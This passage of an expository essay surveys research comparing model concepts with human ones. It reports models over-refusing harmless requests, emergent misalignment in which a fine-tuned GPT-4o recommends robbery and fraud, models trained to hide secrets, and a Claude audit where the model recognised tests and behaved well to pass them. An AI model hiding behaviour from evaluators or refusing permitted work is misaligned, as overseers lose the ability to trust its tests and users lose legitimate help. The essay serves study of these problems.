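How closely a model appears to match people also depends on whether researchers compare its similarities as they are or first adjust them to fit people's. Suppose a vision model represents objects by how yellow and how fruit-like they are. It gives a lemon the vector (2, 1), a tennis ball (2, 0) and a cherry (0, 1). The dot product is 4 for the lemon and ball, 1 for the lemon and cherry, and 0 for the ball and cherry, so the model's odd one out is the cherry. Most people would probably pick the ball. The model has all the information people use but weights it differently. If a researcher halves the first number and doubles the second, the lemon and cherry score 4, the lemon and ball score 1, and the ball becomes the odd one out.

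Researchers can learn such an adjustment from human choices. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* describes one that replaces each vector *x* with *Wx* + *b*, where training chooses the matrix *W* and the constants *b*. In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, an earlier study of vision models, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) learned adjustments from one set of human judgments. These substantially improved agreement with two other sets, so they captured something general about how people judge similarity. But an adjustment is a kind of probe, so good agreement after adjustment shows only that the model contains the relevant information. Without adjustments, bigger models agreed with people no better than smaller ones, though the training data and the training objective affected agreement. The networks represented food and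 animals well, but not objects related to royalty or sports.

A single agreement score can also hide the reasons for agreement. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) therefore derived separate dimensions for people and for VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014. The human dimensions came from 4.7 million odd-one-out choices, and the network's came from 20 million choices simulated from its activations. This produced 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network, and each set explained more than 80% of the variation in similarity.

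The human and network dimensions differ more than those figures suggest. Two experts rated the dimensions and found that most of the human ones concerned meaning, such as being food or being related to technology. Many of the network's were visual, such as being round or green, or combined appearance and meaning, as in "green and organic". Four other networks showed the same pattern. People and a network can both group a lettuce with a cucumber, people because they are vegetables and the network because they are green. Mahner and colleagues also altered images to test what drove the network's dimensions. The dimensions responded largely as their names suggested, but a direct comparison showed that they only approximated human dimensions.

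Language models that learn from text alone have roughly the opposite gap. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models to people on about 4,400 words. An earlier version, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agreed strongly with people on aspects of words unrelated to the senses or movement, such as their emotional qualities, but agreed less on how people experience things through the senses and movement. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and the improvement was associated with its additional training on images. A model's overall resemblance to people therefore depends on which aspects of a concept researchers ask about.

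### Comparing how concepts fit together

A model may also have the right individual concepts but relate them to each other differently than people do. *Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that checks for this using the model's uncertainty. A model that is uncertain between an oak and a maple seems to treat them as similar. If it is uncertain between an elephant and a mushroom, either it has made a serious error or it has grouped them by a feature people wouldn't use, such as their gray color.

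The method starts with a hierarchy that people have already written down, in which oaks and maples are trees, for example. Researchers take the probability that the model gives each answer and add up the probabilities under each broader heading. They then measure how much uncertainty disappears when they consider only the broader headings. The measure of uncertainty is entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

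Suppose a model's probabilities for three answers are 60%, 20% and 20%, which gives an entropy of 1.37 bits. We can then add up the probabilities within each category of a human hierarchy. If all three answers are kinds of tree, the probability of "tree" is 100% and the entropy drops to zero. If the answers are a shark (60%), a whale and a dolphin, the probabilities become 60% for fish and 40% for aquatic mammals. The entropy is then 0.97 bits, so the hierarchy accounts for only 29% of the uncertainty. If the three answers belong to three different categories, the hierarchy accounts for none of it.

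Boggust and colleagues tried this on an image classifier that chooses among 100 classes. Grouping babies, boys, girls, men and women under the heading "people" removed 74% of the classifier's uncertainty about pictures of them, so it seems to have learned that these classes belong together. It hadn't learned headings such as "medium mammals". In half of its mistakes, its candidate answers fell under at least four unrelated headings.

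A mismatch can be a reason to revise the human concepts, because the human hierarchy is sometimes the problem. Sharks, whales and dolphins look alike in tiny pictures, so it is reasonable to group them as large sea animals when gills and blowholes aren't visible. The dataset's designers had also given every heading exactly five classes, which forced them to split vehicles into two arbitrary groups. In another part of the study, medical experts found that hospital records grouped some diseases differently than the World Health Organization's classification did. The organization had recently changed its hierarchy to address some of the same issues the experts raised. An important limitation of the method is that it uses only the model's outputs. If a model gives every answer with complete confidence, there is no uncertainty to analyze, however strangely the model organizes its concepts.

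Abstraction alignment compares a model to a hierarchy that people supply. An older method, latent subclass learning, lets the subdivisions come from the model's activations. Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, trained a probe to answer only a yes-or-no question, such as whether a phrase names a specific person, place, date, quantity or similar item. An ordinary linear probe uses a single direction for this, but theirs had 32 directions, *w*₁ to *w*₃₂, and combined them as

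P(yes) = σ(log Σ exp(*w*ᵢ · *x*)),

where σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. A high score on any one direction is enough for a "yes", so different directions can specialize in different kinds of phrase. Extra terms in the training objective encouraged the probe to use many directions and to assign each phrase clearly to one of them. The probe never saw labels such as "person" or "date". If one of its directions ended up collecting people's names, that distinction must have been prominent in the activations.

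Two language models, ELMo and BERT, formed a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar categories. On a scale from 0 to 1, ELMo's groups matched the human category "person" at 0.81, compared to 0.48 for BERT, which mixed people with countries and nationalities. BERT did better on dates, at 0.70 against ELMo's 0.38. People who label text usually separate counting numbers ("three") from ordering numbers ("third"), but both models grouped small counting numbers with ordering numbers and kept large numbers apart, with the boundary at around seven.

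Michael and colleagues also trained a standard probe on the detailed human labels. For BERT, the probe's overall agreement with those labels was 0.87, while the groups that emerged without them scored about 0.5. Putting every phrase in a single group would have scored 0.23. The standard probe could recover the human categories because BERT encoded the information, but without the labels the method grouped the phrases differently. The lower score doesn't prove that BERT lacks the other categories, because the method can miss existing structure and its result depends on the yes-or-no question that people choose at the start.

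### Harmful requests and refused requests

Comparisons based on fruit and furniture reveal little about the concepts that matter most for alignment, such as harm. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, so in ordinary data the labels "harmful" and "refused" nearly coincide, and a probe meant to detect one could easily detect the other instead. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished the two in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* by looking at a model's errors. Models sometimes refuse harmless requests, perhaps one about how to "kill" a frozen computer program, and sometimes comply with harmful ones.

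They recorded activations at the last word of the user's request and at the end of the whole prompt, after the markers that the chat format adds. At each point, they checked whether the errors lay closer to harmful requests that the model had correctly refused or to harmless requests that it had correctly accepted.

| Model's error | Closer at the end of the request to | Closer at the end of the prompt to |
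|---|---|---|
| Accepts a harmful request | Refused harmful requests | Accepted harmless requests |
| Refuses a harmless request | Accepted harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

The activations tended to follow the human label at the end of the request, but a moment later they followed what the model was about to do. A researcher who read the activations only at the later point and called the result "harm" would have named the wrong property.

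Zhao and colleagues also pushed the model's activations along each direction. Both directions made the model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't show how they differed. The researchers therefore added a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm. Pushing along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This difference can help catch disguised harmful requests. On one set of them given to Qwen2, a detector based on the harmfulness signal caught 75%, compared to 17.8% for a separate safety model.

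Other work partly supports this result. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) also reports that the direction for harm is nearly at right angles to the change in activations that accompanies refusal, in English and several Indian languages. Evidence from interventions is more mixed. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), pushing activations along a harm direction reversed 33% of one Qwen model's judgments. For Llama 3.1 8B, an initial effect of 23% disappeared in a more careful test that used random directions for comparison.

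Separating harm from refusal also doesn't settle what the model's concept of harm covers. Zhao and colleagues found their direction by comparing requests that people had labeled harmful with requests labeled harmless. These labeled sets reflect what developers want models to refuse, which might include some requests that would hurt nobody and leave out some harms. The question about harm shows that the direction is connected to the model's use of the word. Examples of forbidden requests that are harmless, or permitted ones that do damage, would show more clearly where the direction's boundary lies.

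### Moral content

People usually regard harm as a central part of morality, so one might expect a model's refusals to depend on its moral concepts generally. Reblitz-Richardson tested this in OLMo-3, first finding moral directions in the model's activations by comparing moral texts with neutral ones, taken from collections of short stories, fables and ethical scenarios. The test used 42 pairs of closely matched requests that led the model to opposite moral judgments. For each pair, Reblitz-Richardson copied part of the activations from one request to the other and measured how much the model's judgment and its tendency to refuse changed. The table shows the effect of copying only some moral directions, as a share of the effect of copying everything.

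| Moral directions copied | Effect on moral judgment | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Adding more moral directions kept increasing the effect on judgment but not on refusal. A single direction for harm reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal, more than all 16 moral directions together. About three-quarters of the effect on refusal lay outside the moral directions.

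In OLMo-3, the "harm" involved in refusal is mostly not part of "moral content" as the moral texts define it. The evidence that refusal and judgment differ is thin, because with 42 pairs the confidence interval for the overall gap included zero. OLMo-3 is also unusual in that it refused only about 17% of the most serious requests with harmful intent. In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, moral directions accounted for 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgment, while harm alone accounted for 0.59 of the effect on refusal. Qwen's result fell in between and was inconclusive. Two models can thus give similar refusals based on different concepts, and a finding about one may not apply to the other.

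The directions called "moral" may represent moral subject matter more than the difference between right and wrong, since a story about a rescue and a story about a betrayal both count as moral texts. A probe for moral content was 100% accurate at every stage of OLMo-3's training that Reblitz-Richardson examined. This could mean that moral concepts form very early, or that moral and neutral texts are easy to tell apart. Reblitz-Richardson favors the first explanation and cites earlier work in which models seemed to respond to more than the individual words.

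That line of work also compared a model's moral directions with moral foundations theory, which psychologists use to classify people's moral concerns. The theory separates concerns about individuals, such as care and fairness, from concerns that bind groups together, such as loyalty and authority. The model's directions for these concerns all overlapped somewhat, and statistical tests found no sign of this division. If the result holds up, the model has something corresponding to each concern, but these directions don't fall into the theory's two categories. Because the theory is a disputed account of human morality, this is a mismatch with one human ontology of morals and not necessarily with the way most people think.

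### Bad advice and bad characters

In the cases so far, researchers began with a human word and looked for its counterpart in the model. With emergent misalignment, they had to do the reverse. Training a model on a narrow kind of bad output, such as insecure code, can make it behave maliciously in conversations about other things. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of GPT-4o trained on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When a user asked it for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

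Wang and colleagues point out that people would describe the training task with words like "insecure code" but the result with words like "evil". To find a concept that connects the two, they trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's activations. They took the 1,000 latents whose activity had increased most in the misaligned models and tested which ones affected the misbehavior. Strengthening one of the ten latents with the strongest effects made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

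The most influential latent responded to toxic speech by morally dubious characters, and the researchers named it "toxic persona". Several others responded to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice. This suggests an explanation for the odd generalization. A model trained on fiction and online arguments learns what different kinds of speakers say. Training it to give bad car advice strengthens its representation of speakers who would give that advice, and who would also give other harmful advice, such as to rob a bank. A person would probably describe the training examples by their topic or their inaccuracy, but the model seems to have grouped them by the sort of character who would say them.

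The human word "misaligned" doesn't correspond to any one of these latents. Strengthening the toxic persona latent led to more recommendations of illegal acts but not to more factual errors, while a sarcasm latent could cause factual errors. Training on obviously wrong advice activated the sarcasm latents more, and training on subtly wrong advice activated a latent that Wang and colleagues associate with understatement. No trained model's pattern of misbehavior matched the effect of a single latent.

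Even so, the toxic persona latent was a useful warning sign. In the cases the researchers examined, its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Its activity also rose noticeably when only 5% of the training data was bad, a level at which the usual tests still detected no misalignment. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a favorable case for the method, because they already knew which misbehavior they were trying to explain. The latents' names are also less certain than their effects, since the individual words that activated a latent often had no obvious connection to its supposed meaning.

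Later work tested whether the training creates these features or strengthens existing ones. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified the relevant directions before any harmful training and compared their effects with those of random directions. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models, including ones for sarcasm, deception and manipulation. They then searched a million web documents from a public training collection for text linked to the features that affected behavior, and repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and characters who set out to do harm. The grouping that surprised the researchers therefore seems to have come from human writing, although nobody had thought to apply it to bad advice about cars.

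## Can people learn a concept that only the model has?

The link between bad car advice and villainy surprised researchers, but it was easy to understand once they found it, because people already know what a villain is. A model could also have a concept that nobody would recognize. Chess programs are a good place to look for one, since they have long played better than any person and some never learned from people.

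AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that researchers could read many human chess concepts from its network. This is good evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis, because the shared concepts can't have come from human games or writing. But other work suggests that the overlap is only partial. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined another network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the center with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in deeper layers. They describe this as a drift toward alien representations. Alternatively, the network may use the human concepts in its earlier layers and then retain only the information needed to choose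 a move.

### Extracting a concept from AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for some task and contains nothing irrelevant. They represent each concept as a direction in the network's activations.

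To choose a move, AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The search ends up preferring one continuation to the others. If a concept motivates the preferred plan, it should be more strongly present along that plan than along a worse one. Schut and colleagues therefore looked for a vector *v* that satisfies

*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ at every step *t*,

where *z*⁺ₜ stands for the activations *t* moves into the preferred continuation and *z*⁻ₜ for those *t* moves into a worse one. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality. The method favors vectors with few nonzero entries and needs no human labels. They used positions where two versions of AlphaZero of slightly different strength disagreed about the best move, which made it more likely that the concepts were ones AlphaZero had learned late in training.

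Most of the resulting vectors were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them in two steps. To test whether a concept was teachable, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions exemplifying the concept, trained it on some of these positions, and tested it on the rest. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.

To test for novelty, the researchers tried to rebuild each remaining vector from the main patterns in the network's activations, first on grandmasters' games and then on AlphaZero's own games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the better reconstruction no matter how many patterns they used. This removed another 27.1%, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates. However, a concept that people know but rarely use might also pass, because the test covers only what grandmasters have played, not everything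 they have considered.

### Teaching it to grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts from puzzles, without names or descriptions. Each grandmaster attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

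| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error seems too small, since the spread of gains and losses across the 13 concepts implies a standard error of at least 0.3. With the larger error, the average gain would still be more than two standard errors above zero.

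A bigger problem is that the human study had no control group. Nobody gave comparable grandmasters random AlphaZero positions to study, so the improvement may not come from the specific concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lessons might have primed the players to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves in general. They think this is less likely with players at this level, who already look for such moves routinely.

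They did run this control on the AI students. Students that trained on a concept's positions improved more than students that trained on random positions, not only when tested on that concept but also when tested on random positions. The selected positions therefore seem to be good chess lessons in general, and the same could be true for people.

One puzzle shows what the grandmasters were trying to learn. The grandmaster wanted to move a bishop to a natural square in the center. AlphaZero first moves it two squares further along the same diagonal, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, then retreats it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens the Black king's position just enough that White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still come out ahead. Without that pawn move, White would be losing. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles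 for the concept before the lesson and two of four afterward.

Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both familiar ideas in chess, and only the combination was unusual. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear exactly what this puzzle shares with the others for the same concept. Their best description is that the plan exploits the opponent's weaknesses for long-term goals, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces, but that also describes a lot of ordinary good chess. So a person may be able to learn a concept from examples before anyone can define it. But we can't tell whether the grandmaster learned AlphaZero's concept or a different one that leads to the same move in two of the four puzzles.

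Chess is an unusually favorable case for teaching people a model's concepts. Centuries of recorded games show roughly what people know, and ratings measure how well someone plays. AlphaZero is strong enough that researchers can treat its choice as the right answer. The grandmasters could learn directly from positions, so nobody had to put the concepts into words. None of this would be true of an unfamiliar concept that affected how a language model judges harm. There would be no clear outcome, like checkmate, to show that the model was right, and people might reasonably decide not to learn the concept.

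### Giving the concept a word

Another option with language models is to add a word to the model's vocabulary and ask the model what the word means. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model.

A language model first converts each word, or piece of a word, into a vector called an embedding. Hewitt and colleagues added one new word to a model and trained only its embedding, using prompts such as "How do I get promoted? Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the blank. They paired each prompt with a response that had some property, such as being a single sentence, and with the model's usual response. Training adjusted the embedding until the new word made the first kind of response more likely. Because the rest of the model was frozen, the new word could only draw on abilities the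 model already had.

The model can then answer questions about the word, even though its training included no definitions. After learning a word for deliberately wrong answers, Gemma described such answers as "like a digital shrug". A model could make up a description like this, so the researchers tested it by putting it into the prompt in place of the word, a method they call plug-in evaluation.

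In an informal experiment, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of a word for single-sentence answers, and one of its suggestions was "lack". When they followed ordinary questions with "Give me a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's responses fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to the training examples' average of 1.2. The same word reduced the median response of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. They call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that seems unrelated to a human reader but has the same effect on the model.

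They then tested seven properties more systematically. The table shows how much each kind of prompt closed the gap between Gemma's usual responses and the training examples. Another model wrote the long descriptions by summarizing Gemma's answers to a twelve-question questionnaire.

| Property | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 36% |
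| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The new words usually worked well, and so did the long descriptions. But a description can score well without giving the right meaning. The description for wrong answers was an instruction to be confused or unhelpful, reply with random words and include misspellings. It produced even more wrongness than the training examples, but nobody would predict from it that a calm, well-written answer with the wrong date for a battle is also wrong. Plug-in evaluation therefore has the same weakness as testing a probe on familiar data.

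The long descriptions also may not come entirely from Gemma's knowledge of the word. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the summarizing model sometimes drew on Gemma's writing style rather than the content of its answers. For example, Gemma may have used "like" more often when answering questions about the word that means using "like".

Many of the strange synonyms can be explained by the embedding each new word started from, without supposing a hidden machine language. For four of the properties, training started from the embedding of "single". Gemma's synonyms for the word for using "like" included "solitary", "lone" and "isolated", which are synonyms for "single" and had almost no effect. The word for short answers started from "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact" and "precise". Unlike the synonyms for "single", these did shorten the answers, and a person asked for a precise answer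 might also keep it brief. "Lack" is harder to explain by the starting embedding, but a person asked for "a lack answer" might well guess that something should be left out.

All seven properties were human concepts that the researchers had chosen in advance. A later experiment came closer to a machine concept by training a new word for answers that are more probable under a Gemini model than a reference answer is. People have no word for this property and would struggle to recognize it. Using the new word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% for putting five examples in the prompt. So people can ask for a property that they don't understand. As Hewitt and colleagues noted in their earlier position paper, a new word lets people refer to a concept, but they still have to learn what it means.

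### Looking for concepts nobody specified

Someone has to suspect that a concept exists before collecting examples of it or naming it. SAEs could help people notice such concepts. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that SAEs have had mixed results because they did poorly in tests that used them to detect a known concept or make a model express it. They do better when the task is to find an unknown concept, as in answering "What do popular headlines have in common?"

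One of their examples is a study by Jack Lindsey and colleagues of how a language model writes rhyming couplets. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before the model began the second line, latents for "words rhyming with 'it'" and "rabbit" were already active, and that line ended with "rabbit". The model had apparently planned the rhyme, which the researchers confirmed by intervening on it. When the model added 36 and 59, one latent represented a last digit of 5 and another represented a sum of roughly 40 and 50. A researcher would probably not have thought to train a probe for either.

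Unreliable latents also do less harm in this use of SAEs. A "deception" latent that misses some lies is dangerous in a monitor. But if researchers only use a latent to form a hypothesis, such as that headlines about protests get more clicks, they can label the headlines directly and test it without the latent.

Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher couldn't have specified it in advance, though it may be familiar once found. For example, "surprise" would count if nobody had guessed that it predicts clicks. They also define concepts by descriptions in ordinary language. If researchers discard every latent that a language model can't describe, they will find familiar concepts in unexpected places but miss any unfamiliar ones. The latents without good descriptions would be the natural place to look for those, though many are probably noise, especially since SAEs trained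 on the same activations often learn different latents.

### When known concepts stop fitting together

People might also detect a missing concept by its effects on the concepts they already have. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) describe a traveler who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by the distances to the North Pole and the South Pole. The traveler expects that getting closer to one pole always means getting farther from the other, but diving into the ocean brings the traveler closer to both. Without the concept of depth, the traveler can't reconcile the two distances.

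Their test for this kind of conflict uses only the signs of three relationships. Let *s*₁₂ be the similarity between two known concepts, and let *s*₁₃ and *s*₂₃ be their similarities to a third, unknown one. The three are "frustrated", a term borrowed from the physics of magnets, if

sign(*s*₁₂) ≠ sign(*s*₁₃ × *s*₂₃).

Both distances shrink as depth increases, so *s*₁₃ and *s*₂₃ are negative and their product is positive. On the surface, however, one distance rises as the other falls, whereas a positive product would suggest that they rise and fall together. Parisini and colleagues found the same pattern in two real datasets, one of sarcastic and ordinary headlines and one of photographs of gulls and terns.

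| Known concepts | Their relationship | Omitted concept | Its relationship to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to North Pole, distance to South Pole | − | Depth | −, − |
| Positive sentiment, negative sentiment | − | Strength of sentiment | +, + |
| White upperparts, gull-like shape | + | Solid wing pattern | +, − |

In practice, researchers wouldn't have the third concept, so the test uses SAE latents as candidates for it. The known concepts come from a concept bottleneck model, which must predict from concepts that people have named. Many directions in the activations have nothing to do with the task, so Parisini and colleagues train an unrestricted model on the same task and, when measuring similarity, give more weight to directions that affect its predictions, especially in cases where its predictions are uncertain. The frustration score for a pair of known concepts is the size of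 *s*₁₃ × *s*₂₃ for the latent that conflicts with them most.

In 50 simulations of each kind of world, the scores were higher on a round Earth than on a flat one. Scores based on ordinary similarity didn't distinguish the two. In 600 artificial datasets, a frustrating hidden concept made the concept bottleneck model less accurate but didn't similarly hurt the unrestricted model, so the task hadn't become harder. For the headlines and the birds, adding the omitted concept to the model reduced frustration between the two known concepts.

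The results on real data are weak evidence that the method can discover anything. Both had a *p*-value of 0.0488, just under the usual 0.05 cutoff. Parisini and colleagues also knew which concept was missing, because they had removed it after choosing three concepts with the right pattern of signs. A real search would start with a high score and an SAE latent that might not have an obvious meaning. A high score also doesn't prove that the known concepts are inconsistent, because three quantities can all be negatively correlated with one another as long as the correlations aren't too strong.

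The test can also miss important concepts. On the simulated flat Earth, depth still affects how far away a buried treasure is, so a treasure hunter who ignores it will make mistakes. But depth has no relationship to the two distances there, so it causes no frustration. The same could happen with the invented threat detector. If the model's unfamiliar concept were unrelated to "violent words" and "threat", or related to both in the expected way, the relationship between "violent words" and "threat" would look normal.

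### Asking another model to translate

A more direct approach is to have a language model read the activations and explain them in English. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to do this. An activation oracle receives a question, such as "Is this statement true?", along with some placeholder symbols. At each placeholder, the researchers add an activation vector *v* from the model under study to the oracle's own activations *h*:

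*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v* / ‖*v*‖.

This scales *v* to the same length as *h*, so the oracle can read activations from different sources. In training, the oracle then learns to answer three kinds of question about these activations: what instructions the model had received, whether a text has some property, and which words came just before or after the activations.

The oracles could do more than their training tasks required. In one test, models gave hints about a secret word but had learned never to say it. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. In another test, the oracle identified a hidden instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. The secrets didn't appear in readable form in the text, and the oracle had not been trained on activations from models trained this way.

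These secrets had short English answers, though, and even with them the oracles have serious problems. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports that oracles invent details, give answers too vague to be wrong, and may reconstruct the original text from the activations and then answer from the text alone. An oracle that does the last is close to the human simulator in the vault problem, because it reports what a reader of the text would conclude, which may not be what the model has represented.

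To discourage this, Bauer and colleagues trained oracles on a model's own written reasoning. Another language model split each piece of reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the words of the first. Along with some smaller changes, this raised the oracles' score on a new benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The oracles' answers became more specific but were still often made up. Sampling several answers and keeping only those that agree helps. In their version of the secret-word test, 46.6% of single answers were right. When they accepted a word only if at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of cases produced an answer.

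Agreement between samples doesn't show that the oracle is right if it makes the same mistake every time. An oracle that has learned to answer "Is this a threat?" from human labels works like a probe that answers in words. If the model under study has only a feature for violent words, the oracle could confidently answer "yes" to every violent joke. Its training doesn't teach it to reply that the model groups these messages in a way the question doesn't capture.

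### Can English describe a concept it has no word for?

English can describe concepts it has no word for. Hewitt and colleagues accept in their position paper that a long description might exist for any machine concept. People who had no word for "house" could still describe one, but repeating the description every time would be tedious, and they couldn't easily build on it to form words like "houseboat". If this is right, a translator that uses only human vocabulary could in principle explain an unfamiliar concept by combining familiar ones. The chess study offers some support, since AlphaZero's plans combined ideas that grandmasters already knew.

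It also shows how little such a description might help. "Exploit weaknesses to achieve long-term goals" uses only familiar words and is probably true of AlphaZero's concept, but nobody could choose the right move from it. Schut and colleagues point out that any description will make a concept sound like ones people already have, because those are the concepts our words refer to. A translator could therefore make a strange concept seem ordinary, and people would be less likely to question a more fluent description.

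We can look for what a description leaves out by trying to rebuild the activations from it. Bauer and colleagues are optimistic about natural language autoencoders, a 2026 method that learns to explain activations without human-written answers. Like an SAE, the method rebuilds the activations from an intermediate description, but the description is text. A large reconstruction error would suggest that the text had left something out, but a small error wouldn't prove that people had understood the text, because it could contain words like "lack" that convey more to a model than to people.

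People can check an oracle's description of a concept by using it to predict how the model will group new cases. In the invented example, an oracle might describe the model's concept as "threat". If a person sorted the difficult messages by that description, their labels would usually differ from the feature's. This would show that "threat" is the wrong translation, and the misclassified messages would be useful for teaching someone the model's actual concept, whether or not it has a name.

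## How can alignment work proceed when no human concept fits?

If the company finds out that "threat" is the wrong translation, it can improve the probe's training data or coin a word for the model's own concept. Neither helps if the company needs the model to act on the human concept of a threat and nothing in the model corresponds to that concept. Researchers have proposed several ways to proceed in that case, but some of them need more translation than they seem to.

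### Building the human concepts in

A concept bottleneck model forces a network to reason through concepts that people have chosen. The first part of the network, *g*, turns an input *x* into a list of scores *c*, one for each human concept. The second part, *f*, has to predict the answer *y* from those scores alone:

*c* = *g*(*x*), then *y* = *f*(*c*)

For the threat detector, the concepts might be "names a target", "mentions harm", "sets a condition" and "is a joke". People label each training message for all four. A reviewer who later disagrees with a verdict can see which score was wrong, correct it and rerun *f*.

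Pang Wei Koh and colleagues, who named concept bottleneck models in 2020, tested them on bird photographs and knee X-rays. The models were about as accurate as ordinary ones, and correcting their concept scores made them more accurate. But birdwatchers and doctors had already worked out which concepts matter for those tasks.

Accuracy drops when the list leaves out something the task needs. Four yes-or-no concepts allow only 16 patterns, and *f* has to treat all messages with the same pattern alike. A veiled threat about a child's bus could get the same pattern as a neighbor's remark about the timetable. Parisini and colleagues' simulations showed this kind of accuracy loss when the missing concept conflicted with the known ones.

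Accuracy can also recover because of leakage, a flaw in which the scores carry information beyond the concepts they are named for. The scores are usually numbers between 0 and 1. If training rewards the final answer as well as the scores, *g* might learn to give "mentions harm" a score of 0.90 for harmless gossip and 0.93 for veiled threats. The second part of the network can use that difference, while a reviewer reads both scores as "yes". Rounding every score to 0 or 1 removes most of this extra information, but the model then loses the accuracy it had regained.

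Arbital considers a similar restriction on an AI's whole model of the world. The programmers would allow only hypotheses written in a causal language they can read, such as diagrams of variables that influence one another over time. They would hope that the best hypothesis has a category for diamonds, or at least lets them trace a picture of a diamond to its cause. The plan fails if the best available diagram just simulates another program, because the diamonds are then represented inside that program, where nobody can find them. This is a large-scale form of leakage, and the AI that could consider only indivisible atoms had the same problem when it explained quantum physics as the output of a giant computer.

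*Constituting What Counts* proposes a lighter restriction, in which people decide which objects exist in a situation and machines infer the processes involving them. In the invented example, people would decide who counts as a sender or a target, and the model could find unfamiliar patterns in how threats unfold. The paper justifies this division by human accountability, so its argument doesn't depend on machines being bad at recognizing objects. The division helps only if the mismatch isn't about the objects themselves.

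### Judging a signal by its effects

Researchers may not need to know whether a signal matches a human concept, as long as the signal predicts the behavior that matters or can be used to change that behavior in the right way. Part of the interpretability field moved toward this view in late 2025. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explains that his team at Google DeepMind has turned away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and now prefers work it can check on today's models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, in which the team argues for the change, recommends choosing a "proxy task", a measurable task on which success would convince researchers that they had made progress toward the real goal.

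Its main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on the model and found no misaligned behavior. The model had become better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from its activations, it misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases. SAEs did no better than this simple method.

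Removing the direction revealed behavior the tests had missed, and this didn't require proof that the direction matched what people mean by "knowing that you are being tested". But the name still affects how we interpret the 8%. If the direction also represented some general caution, subtracting it could have caused misbehavior that the model wouldn't show even outside a test.

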